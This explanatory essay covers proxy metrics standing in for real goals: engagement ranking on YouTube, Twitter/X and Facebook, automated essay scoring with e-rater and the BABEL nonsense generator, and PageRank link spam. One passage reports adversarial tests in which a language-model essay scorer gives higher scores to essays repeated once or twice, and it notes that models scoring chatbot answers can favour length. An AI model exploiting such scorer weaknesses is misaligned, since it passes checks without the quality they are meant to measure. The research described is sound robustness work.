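The exemption for subscribers may be a bigger gap. The same review describes an audit of real users in which people with high racial resentment saw more extremist content because they typically subscribed to extremist channels. YouTube's limits therefore have the least effect on the people who see the most of this material, and the 70 percent figure excludes the channels they subscribe to.

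*YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) found that people shared more videos from conspiracy-oriented channels on other sites around the time of the 2019 change. The paper suggests that the channels may have changed their videos to comply with the new policy, or that YouTube may have replaced the demoted videos with milder ones from the same channels. Either would be a common way for a limit to fail to achieve its purpose. But sharing also rose for a control set of channels, and the paper acknowledges that sharing may be unrelated to recommendations, so this is weak evidence that the policy failed.

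A more recent audit, *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms for YouTube* (2025), found that recommendations led towards videos with higher engagement, measured partly by comments. The effect was much stronger in Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed, than among longer videos. This does not show that YouTube ignores satisfaction, because videos that people like also tend to attract comments, and recommending a video brings it more viewers who might comment.

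Viewers can try to correct the ranking themselves. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) lists six methods, including disliking a video, deleting it from the watch history and pressing "Not interested". It also points out that many studies cover how people come to receive political videos, but few cover how they get rid of them.

### Satisfaction over the long term

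Wu and colleagues describe a newer ranker, now in use across YouTube, that tries to estimate how much a recommendation adds to a viewer's satisfaction over time. For each viewer it predicts her future satisfaction if she clicks on a given video, R_clk, and if she leaves the list without clicking on anything, R_abd. The second is not zero, because she may find something else on the home page or come back later. The ranker orders videos by

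p_clk / (p_clk + p_abd) × (R_clk − R_abd)

p_clk is the chance that the viewer clicks the video when she reaches it in the list, and p_abd is the chance that she abandons the list at that point.

Suppose R_abd is 8. The first fraction is 0.6 for video X and 0.4 for video Y, and R_clk is 10 for X and 12 for Y. Without R_abd, X would rank first, with a score of 6.0 to Y's 4.8. With R_abd included, Y ranks first, with 1.6 to X's 1.2, because Y adds 4 to what the viewer would have had anyway and X adds only 2.

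When the researchers set R_abd to zero in a live test, satisfaction from watch-page recommendations rose by 0.2 percent, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46 percent. A team that measured only watch-page satisfaction would have chosen the ranker that lowered satisfaction across the site.

The first version of the new system raised YouTube's satisfaction metric by 0.21 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.38), and adding the chance of abandonment raised it by a further 0.66 percent. "Long-term" overstates the time span involved, because the ranker trains on the past few days of behaviour and the experiments lasted about a week. Neither would detect a viewer who slowly comes to regret her viewing habit over a year. The satisfaction metric also appears to rely on predicted survey answers, and if so, it shares their weaknesses.

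YouTube has since made this aim public. In a February 2026 copy of its help page for creators, YouTube states that its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". The company advises creators to ask whether their audience likes a video instead of whether the algorithm favors it. To judge what audiences like, YouTube still uses clicks and viewing time, but it now also uses likes, "not interested" responses and survey answers. The page does not give the weights of these signals or specify how long "long-term" is.

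## Engagement in place of what users value

YouTube added surveys to its ranking because watch time did not measure whether viewers were glad they had watched. Most large platforms still order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement. They infer what people want from what people do, an approach economists call revealed preference. This can differ from a considered preference, which a person endorses on reflection. Someone who reads angry posts until one in the morning reveals a preference for them, but may say the next day that he would rather have slept.

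Even a deliberate choice can reveal very little about what a user values. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 internal Meta document from a court case between Massachusetts and the company. When a setting that hid like counts was off by default, 0.72 percent of users turned it on, but 35 percent left it on when it was the default. The default would hardly matter if the choice reflected a firm preference. Other Meta documents in the case describe young users who rarely changed their settings and found it "overwhelming" to try.

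### One user with two selves

Engagement can mislead even a platform that aims only to make its users happy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it to be kind, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one user, who goes through a feed item by item. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and she moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self while she is interested, and costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item she remains interested with probability *q*. Once her interest ends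 she gains nothing more, but she can leave only when an item fails to catch the impulsive self. The expected number of items she views, T, and her expected net benefit, S, are

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The terms containing *q* describe the part of the session she wants, and those containing *p* describe the part she doesn't. If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app. The table uses the invented values *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9.

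| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

As the platform raises *p*, usage almost doubles while the benefit falls by nine-tenths, and then the user suddenly quits. The platform could also have reached 19 items with *p* at zero by offering content that held her real interest for longer (a *q* of about 0.947). The session length would have been the same, but her net benefit would have been 19 instead of 1.

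More engaging content may also be better content. Suppose that *v* rises with *p*, as in *v* = 2 + *p*. Her benefit then grows at first and peaks at 14.7, when *p* is about 0.68 and she views 12 items. A platform that kept maximizing engagement would continue until she viewed about 30 items and gained nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore reject both the view that engagement is always a good guide and the view that anything that appeals to impulse is harmful.

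The model shows that usage and benefit can diverge, but not how often they do. It also assumes that the reflective self's wishes are what counts and that she correctly predicts what a visit will be worth to her. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that the problem should be common, because quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements and so dominate the data. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper with no new measurements.

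### What Twitter's ranking selected

The best direct comparison comes from an audit of Twitter in February 2023, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of them. To separate the effect of the ranking from people's own choices of whom to follow, they also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

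The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political out-group (people on the other side of politics), by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers also felt worse about their out-group after reading the algorithm's selection, by 0.17 standard deviations.

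Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer, so for politics, what people did conflicted with what they said they wanted. Across all tweets, engagement still gave a weak indication of what users wanted.

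Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the 20 or so that person had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than the algorithm's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also removed hostility towards the reader's own side but left hostility towards the other side about the same. The researchers avoided most of this problem by breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility to the out-group.

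The simulation was exploratory and drew from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Answers given seconds after reading a tweet only roughly measure what people would prefer after more thought. A user might want fewer posts from their opponents and still think, on reflection, that they ought to see some.

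In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal achievement, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts in their feeds. The rank correlation between users' own values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, but the correlation with the values that X's algorithm amplified was −0.15. The mismatch was worse for Democrats, and in a replication the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans.

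Likes and reposts correlated with people's values (0.22 to 0.41), but replies hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with a post may receive more posts like it. This explanation is tentative because the data on individual behaviour contained only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and few were replies. If it is right, X's choice of weights causes part of the problem, and the company could fix that part without giving up engagement data.

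### Facebook's weights for comments and anger

Facebook made a similar choice of weights in a hurry. In late 2017 its users were liking, commenting and resharing less than before, according to CNN's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The company responded with a metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which gave different points to likes, comments and replies to event invitations. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook tried to make its platform a happier place* (2021). In an internal note from 21 December 2017, quoted by CNN, the writer asked how staff could use "rigorous research and science" to set the weights "in a little over one month". A spokeswoman replied that MSI was based on significant research and that Facebook had tested several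 versions before launch.

Facebook had already begun to favour emotional reactions. From 2017 its algorithm counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes, according to internal documents reported by Merril and Oremus (2021) in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. The company reasoned that a reaction showed a post had made a greater emotional impression than a like did, according to Nieman Lab (2021). But that impression could be unwelcome. According to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, Zuckerberg even encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked, and they did not know that this would promote those posts.

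Suppose one post gets 200 likes and another gets 30 likes and 40 angry reactions. If only these signals count and each angry reaction is worth five likes, the second post scores 230 points to the first post's 200. The second post's score drops to 90 if each angry reaction is worth 1.5 likes, and to 30 if angry reactions count for nothing.

Facebook's actual weights followed roughly that path. A staff member had warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’*, a repost of the Washington Post's report. Facebook dropped a proposal to reduce the weights that year, then cut the weight of a reaction to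 1.5 likes in 2020. A blogger's summary of the same report, *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, adds that the company later set the angry reaction's weight to zero with no effect on engagement. This suggests that the weight was no longer helping even the proxy. It is weaker evidence about the original weight of five, which Facebook had probably already reduced.

Publishers noticed the change too. Jonah Peretti of BuzzFeed complained in an email that divisive posts were doing best. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts on animals and self-care had trouble reaching people. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its audience, as The Wall Street Journal notes, so Peretti had a commercial reason to complain. Still, the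 example shows that a quarrel between strangers could score well on a metric meant to bring friends and family closer.

In 2018 Facebook compared people who had the new MSI ranking with a group that did not. The number reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5 percent higher with MSI, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being, as Cunningham and colleagues report from internal documents. MSI therefore seems to have missed its stated aim of improving well-being, at least over six months. These results do not show that MSI made the average user unhappy, but people in the comparison group were still reading posts by publishers who had adapted to MSI, so the test would have missed any harm caused by changes in what publishers wrote. In 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political and social posts based on predicted comments and shares.

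### Experiments on real feeds

One way to test whether engagement ranking does great harm is to remove it and see whether outcomes improve. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to largely chronological feeds. Over three months, these users' average time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram, but the researchers found no measurable change in polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on polarization.

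These results count against the claim that engagement ranking quickly makes people more hostile to each other. The fall in time spent is harder to interpret, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people would spend less time on a feed if it became either duller or easier to stop using. Chronological order also increased the share of material from untrustworthy sources by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram, because the normal ranking included measures of quality as well as engagement.

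The experiments may also have removed the algorithm too late. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed. When people in this group were assigned to the algorithmic feed, their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations and their views on policy and current news became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Of those who switched, 25 percent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not move people's views back. Neither switch changed affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the other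 one.

The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. This may explain why Meta's experiments found no effect. It also means that the algorithm had probably partly shaped the chronological feeds in the Twitter audit. The asymmetry could have another cause, since people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not record. A change of opinion also does not prove that the feed served its users badly, because they may fully endorse their new views. But a ranking objective made up of likes and replies does not measure such effects, whether good or bad.

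Other researchers have kept the algorithmic feed and changed what it promotes. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility down people's feeds on X. After ten days, affective polarization had fallen by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Results from more artificial settings are mixed. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports experimental evidence for the claim in its title. But *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found that slanted YouTube-style recommendations had little short-term effect on polarization in three experiments on gun policy and the minimum wage.

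The largest of these tests ran for six months around the 2024 US election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two of these moved constructive posts up, and one also moved toxic posts down. Another added news from credible sources. The other two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both parties and the other with posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties.

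Together, the five alternatives reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, or 1.5 points on the scale that Piccardi and colleagues used. Polarization was one of ten outcomes, and the P value was just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so this result would be weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing because all five alternatives moved polarization in the same direction and the earlier experiment on X found a similar effect. A permanent change could have a larger effect, since the extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what other people posted.

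Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't necessarily the best one even for its business. However, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from the feeds with added news and challenges to stereotypes, which may have displaced posts that people wanted. A feed can reduce polarization, which many people want for society, while giving its users less of what they value. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones came closest to serving both goals. It reduced polarization by 0.042, and users' experiences did not worsen by a statistically significant amount.

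### What platforms report about quality and surveys

Platforms have commercial reasons to look beyond engagement. Cunningham and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with people from seven large platforms and on leaked and published company research. Participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement keeps more users than chronological order does. They also believed that using many measures of an item's quality in ranking, such as scores for clickbait or spam, increases retention (the share of users who keep coming back) still further. Long comments, bookmarks and follows generally seemed to predict retention better than actions that take little effort.

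In an unusually long test, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality measures. After a month, those users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else, so a one-month test would have favoured the worse feed even by the company's own standard.

Five of the seven platforms also asked users about individual posts and trained models to predict the answers. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explained only about 4 percent of the variation. Weak predictions can still help when a platform ranks thousands of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. In another test, Facebook predicted what people would dislike using clicks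 on the button that hides a post. The share of posts that users rated worth their time rose, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 percent.

Surveys give companies some discretion over what counts as a user's preference. People answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world, and platforms have tried different wordings until the answers matched their existing quality scores. Former Facebook employees say the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible way to find a useful signal, but it makes the survey a less independent check on the company's judgement.

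Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Retention would be a fairly easy test to pass anyway, because the user in the earlier table keeps coming back as long as her net benefit is above zero. A platform that judged its feed by retention would reject a *p* of 0.92, at which she quits, but accept 0.9, at which she gets a tenth of the benefit she could have had.

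## Length and vocabulary in place of writing quality

Schools and testing companies want to know how well students write, but having trained people read every essay is slow and expensive, so many use software that predicts the grade a human reader would give. Here the goal G is writing quality, the label is the human grade, and the proxy M is the software's score.

Specialists in testing call an abstract quality such as writing ability a construct. A measure can lack construct validity because it leaves out part of the construct, such as the strength of an argument, or because it counts something that doesn't belong to it, such as a habit of using long words. A high correlation with the construct doesn't make a measure valid. Children's shoe sizes predict how well they read, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but shoe size doesn't measure reading ability.

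### How the software scores an essay

Ellis Page, who pioneered automated scoring in the 1960s, called the qualities that matter in an essay "trins" and their measurable stand-ins "proxes". Apt word choice, for example, is a trin. A computer could not judge it directly, but it could count how many of the essay's words were not on a list of common words, and that count is a prox.

Developers usually start with a few hundred essays that people have already graded. The software extracts features from each essay, such as its length, its rare words, its errors and its linking phrases. A statistical procedure then finds the weights that bring the combined features closest to the human grades. Suppose it produces this invented formula:

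M = 1 + 0.004L + 0.1R + 0.1D − 0.3E

L is the number of words, R is the number of rare words per 100 words, D is the number of linking phrases such as "however", and E is the number of errors per 100 words.

| Essay | L | R | D | E | Software's score | Careful reader's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical strong essay | 500 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Typical weak essay | 150 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 | 1 |
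| Short, well-argued essay | 250 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 5 |
| Long, empty essay | 700 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 5.3 | 1 |

The formula works on the two typical essays because good writers tend to write more in the time allowed. But no term in it depends on whether an essay makes sense, and the empty essay scores 2.9 points higher than the well-argued one. Of that difference, 1.8 points come from length, 0.6 from rare words and 0.5 from linking phrases.

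The best-studied real system is e-rater, which the American testing organisation ETS has used since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with ten features and no direct word count. Length still affects the score. One feature is the average length of the essay's parts, such as main points and supporting ideas, so padding raises it. This feature and one for organisation generally had the highest weights. The error features also slightly favour longer essays, because the software adds one to the number of errors before dividing by the number of words. A faultless essay therefore has an adjusted error rate of 1/200 if it is 200 words long and 1/800 if it is 800 words long.

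Two features compare an essay's vocabulary with that of graded essays on the same topic, but on average they made up only 15 percent of the total weight. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2008 study in which content explained 1 to 6 percent of the variation in scores from Criterion, ETS's classroom program based on e-rater.

### Essays written to fool e-rater

In an early ETS test of the software, *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), specialists in writing, linguistics, testing and software wrote essays that they hoped e-rater would score too high or too low. They found it easier to raise the score than to lower it. The National Council of Teachers of English, which opposes machine scoring, summarises the results in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*. Two human readers came within one point of each other 92 percent of the time, but e-rater and a human reader did so only 65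 percent of the time. Some essays that got e-rater's top score of 6 repeated whole paragraphs. Others borrowed key phrases from the question and agreed with its argument when the task was to analyse it. Essays with subtle transitions or many literary allusions scored lower than they deserved.

In 2014 Les Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at MIT, and three students built the BABEL generator to see how far length and vocabulary could substitute for writing quality. It takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words. An essay containing "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration" received a 6. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports scores for 38 such essays on ETS's practice site for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American test for admission to graduate school. The scores ranged from 4 to 6,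 and 16 essays got a 6. (Perelman's website, *BABEL Generator*, also mentions an essay that received 0 for being off topic.) Fourteen of the 16 essays were between 950 and 999 words long. This is consistent with a reward for length, though a proper test would also compare the lengths of the 22 essays that scored lower.

ETS's own researchers confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale when they ran 106,239 BABEL essays through e-rater for *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). The 2014 version gave most of the essays a 4 or 5. A 2016 version with new measures of coherence and grammar gave noticeably lower scores on three of the five writing tasks, but the researchers still judged the scores much too high.

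BABEL shows that a meaningless essay can score well, but no student could write like that from memory in an exam, as Perelman agrees. He worries instead that students will memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs. The evidence on these milder tactics is mixed. In a 2014 ETS study, researchers replaced up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80 to 90 percent of the scores did not change. Perelman replies that 5 percent is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

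### Agreement with human graders

The traditional defence of e-rater is that it agrees with human readers as often as they agree with each other. Burstein and Chodorow, in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, put both rates at about 92 percent. Attali and Burstein add evidence that the scores measure something stable about a student. Among almost 2,000 school students who each wrote on two topics, the correlation between a student's two e-rater scores was 0.59, compared with 0.58 for the average grade of two human readers.

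These results come from ordinary essays, in which length and quality rise together. Attali and Burstein themselves point out that software that counted only words would agree with human graders almost as well but would clearly not be valid. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman uses their point to argue against automated scoring in general. Length could also explain why the scores are stable, since a student who writes a long essay on one topic will probably write a long one on the next.

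Comparing scores with evidence from outside the test is more informative. In a 2002 study that NCTE summarises, human graders' scores tracked students' marks in writing-intensive courses and their own reports of their writing ability better than e-rater's scores did, though both sets of scores were only weakly related to these measures.

A scoring program's close agreement with human readers on ordinary essays is therefore weak evidence that it will agree with them on essays written for the machine. On such essays in the 2001 contest, e-rater's agreement with readers was 27 percentage points lower than the readers' agreement with each other.

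### Human checks and nonsense filters

ETS can avoid much of the problem by not counting the machine's score. Under the "check score" model that Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe, a person and e-rater each grade the essay. If the two grades are close, the human grade stands. If they are not, a second person reads the essay and the two human grades are averaged. A BABEL essay would gain nothing, because the first reader would give it a very low grade and e-rater's high score would only trigger another reading. Students would therefore have little incentive to optimize their writing for e-rater.

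However, Perelman quotes a 2020 ETS web page that describes a different rule for the GRE, under which the final score is the average of the human and e-rater scores when they closely agree. Suppose a one-point gap counts as close agreement, and a padded essay gets a 3 from the reader and a 4 from e-rater. The student would receive a 3 under the check-score model but a 3.5 with averaging. Averaging therefore limits the gain from padding but doesn't remove it.

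The other safeguard is software that detects suspicious essays. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that later versions of e-rater send essays with repeated text straight to human readers. Cahill and colleagues trained a filter to recognise BABEL essays from e-rater's own features. It classified all 41,260 test essays correctly. It also flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams, by the paper's detailed count (the abstract gives 76). Human graders had scored all but one of these at 1 or less or marked them as unscorable. ETS patented the method in 2023 (*Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays*).

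The filter works so well partly because BABEL uses far rarer words than students do, so the filter can identify the generator's style without checking whether a text makes sense. Cahill and colleagues also tried a measure closer to that goal, the average similarity in meaning between pairs of words in an essay. For short opinion essays on an English test, this averaged 0.132 for students and 0.093 for BABEL, and the scores overlapped very little. For summaries of two sources, the student average was only 0.103 and the scores overlapped considerably. They acknowledge that essays mixing nonsense with reasonable text may be harder to catch than pure BABEL.

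### Do human graders also reward length?

Word counts predict human grades because people give longer essays higher grades. This may be justified, since a longer essay has room for more reasons and examples, but hurried graders may also use length as a shortcut. ETS notes that researchers know little about what goes on in a grader's mind. If graders do take that shortcut, their grades are biased, and software trained on those grades will copy the bias, much as the health-care software reproduced unequal spending.

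Human graders can still disregard length when a text is obviously padded. In the 2001 study, they gave very low scores to some essays with repeated paragraphs, even though e-rater gave those essays a 6. Perelman recalls that in the early 1980s, readers at Brooklyn College noticed a batch of exam papers that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph.

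*Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) offers the explanation that human graders appear to apply conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. The invented formula always gives two points for 500 extra words, but a human grader can give none if those words repeat what came before.

### Groups that e-rater scores differently

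On one GRE task, e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human graders. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools there might be teaching students to memorise long passages. Human graders would mark these down as off topic, but e-rater would give them credit for good grammar and structure. Perelman also points out that e-rater misses errors in the use of "a" and "the", which he thinks may favour native Mandarin speakers. Coaching looks like the better explanation, because essays from Taiwan, where Mandarin is also spoken, showed no such gap.

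E-rater gave African American test-takers lower scores than human graders did. Perelman attributes this to the software being good at spotting non-standard verb forms, which are common in some varieties of African American English. If he is right, an error count can be unfair even when every error it records is a real departure from standard English, because the software detects some kinds of error better than others. *Comparing Human and Automated Essay Scoring for Prospective Graduate Students* (2016), however, found similar average scores from people and software for students with and without learning disabilities or attention deficit disorder, although the groups differed in essay length and spelling.

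Ramineni and Williamson report that check scoring kept the group differences from harming test-takers' final GRE scores, a protection that tests scored only by software don't have.

### State tests

Thomas and Uminsky reported in 2020 that at least 22 US states used essay-grading software, but their figure does not separate states where a person also reads each essay from those where only the software scores it. Cahill and colleagues say that states often see automated scoring as a way to save time and money, which gives them a reason to limit human reading. If no person checks flagged essays, the remaining options are to accept the software's score or to give a zero, which Cahill and colleagues suggest for online practice tests. Australia planned to introduce automated scoring of writing in its national school tests by 2020 but postponed it indefinitely after criticism.

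### Language models as graders

Newer scoring systems use language models, which learn their own representation of a text instead of relying on hand-picked features. For *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) trained one, DeBERTa, on 15,528 graded essays by American school students. Its agreement with human graders on new essays was 0.87, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then altered the essays and measured how the scores changed.

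| Change to the essay | Average change in score (scale of 1 to 6) |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole essay once | +0.93 |
| Repeat the whole essay twice | +1.28 |
| Add ten words typical of high-scoring essays | −0.09 |
| Add a paragraph of impressive but empty sentences | −0.05 |
| Shuffle the essay's lines and paragraphs | −0.06 |
| Shuffle all the words | −2.10 |

Adding fancy vocabulary no longer raised scores, but adding length did. Nearly 80 percent of essays gained at least one point when their text was repeated once. Students rarely submit the same text twice in one essay, so the training data probably contained little to show that repetition is worthless. A simple filter could catch exact copies. It would be harder to make the model's scores reflect the order of paragraphs, which readers need to follow an argument. The study is preliminary and tested only one model, so other language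 models may behave differently. Models that score chatbots' answers during training can also favour length.

General-purpose chatbots can also grade essays without special training. The Hechinger Report describes an ETS test in which GPT-4o used the same scoring guide as human graders and scored essays almost a point lower on average. That average doesn't show whether the model favours length or a particular style. It also doesn't show whether the model was equally harsh on everyone, in which case students' ranking would stay the same and the testing company could add the difference back.

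Language models also make it much easier for students to produce the features that older scoring software measures. *AI-generated Essays* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports limitations in e-rater's scoring of essays that AI had written or heavily influenced, and recommends new features that capture deeper thinking. A student at home can now submit a long essay with varied vocabulary and almost no errors without having worked out its argument. A filter for incoherence won't catch it, because the text makes sense. Better measures of reasoning would not fully solve this either, because even a well-reasoned essay may be no evidence of what the student can do.

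## Ranking signals in place of useful pages

A search company's goal G is to show people pages that they will find useful. Its software can't observe usefulness, so it ranks pages by a proxy M, made up of signals such as the words on a page and the links that point to it. Website owners often earn more when their pages rank higher, so they have a reason to find out what the signals are. They can change a page, see where it appears in Google a few days later and try again. Improving a page's position is called search engine optimization (SEO), a business that Fortune (2024) valued at $76 billion for 2023.

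Early search engines relied heavily on matching keywords. Brin and Page's 1998 paper on Google, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, reports that the top result for "Bill Clinton" on one popular engine was a joke of the day. Site owners also wrote descriptions that search engines could read but visitors never saw, and these had largely failed as a signal because owners abused them. Google's new signal, PageRank, also depended on links from other people's pages.

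### Links as votes

PageRank treats each link as a vote, and a vote counts for more if it comes from a page with a high rank of its own. A page divides its vote equally among the pages it links to. If pages T₁ to Tₙ link to page A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T, then A's score is

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d(PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ))

Brin and Page imagine a surfer who follows links at random and sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's score reflects how often the surfer lands on it. The chance of following a link is *d*, which they usually set to 0.85. On this scale the average score is 1, as long as every page has at least one outgoing link. A page that nobody links to scores 0.15.

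PageRank is a good proxy for usefulness if people mostly link to pages they think are worth visiting. Suppose a mattress seller creates 100 pages that link only to his shop, and nobody else links to any of them. Each page scores 0.15, so the shop scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 100 × 0.15 = 12.9. If the shop then links back to all 100 pages, their scores rise to about 0.55 each and the shop's rises to 46.5. An honest shop would need about 545 links from average pages, each with ten outgoing links, to match that score.

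Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, prove that a single target page scores highest when all the made-up pages link only to it and it links back to them. Sellers can do better by cooperating. Suppose two shops have 100 made-up pages each. If the shops link to each other instead of back to those pages, both rise from 46.5 to 86. A ring of three or more such shops, each linking to the next, also gives every shop 86. The total score of all the pages stays the same, but less of it goes to the made-up pages, which no customer needs to find. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina write that spammers already used all these techniques widely.

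Brin and Page had suggested that such manipulation could become "nearly impossible" if the bored surfer jumped only to a chosen page or group of pages. The seller's 100 pages would then start with a score of zero instead of 0.15, so they would have none to pass on. But the claim was too optimistic, because spammers also plant links on other people's sites, such as unmoderated bulletin boards. One such link on a page the surfer can reach would bring score into the network again.

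### When a public rule still works

The mattress seller illustrates strategic adaptation, in which those being ranked learn the signal and produce it without the quality it used to indicate. YouTube uploaders did the same with misleading thumbnails. Manheim and Garrabrant class such cases as adversarial, but these people seldom want to damage the ranking. As *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) puts it, they "merely want to game it for their own benefit". Their response is therefore partly predictable, and designers can allow for it in the ranking rule.

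*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy an attic full of unread ones. In the paper's model, a "jury" publishes a rule for accepting "contestants", who then change their features only if being accepted is worth more to them than the change costs. The jury wants to accept the people who deserved it before they changed anything.

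Suppose useful pages have at least 50 genuine links and other pages have fewer. A bought link costs $10, and a place on the first page of results is worth $205, so an owner will buy up to 20 links. If the search engine publishes a cut-off of 50, every page with 30 or more genuine links can reach the first page. If it raises the cut-off to 70, a page with 50 genuine links can qualify for $200, but a page with 49 would need to spend $210, more than the place is worth. The higher cut-off therefore accepts only the useful pages, even though owners know what it is.

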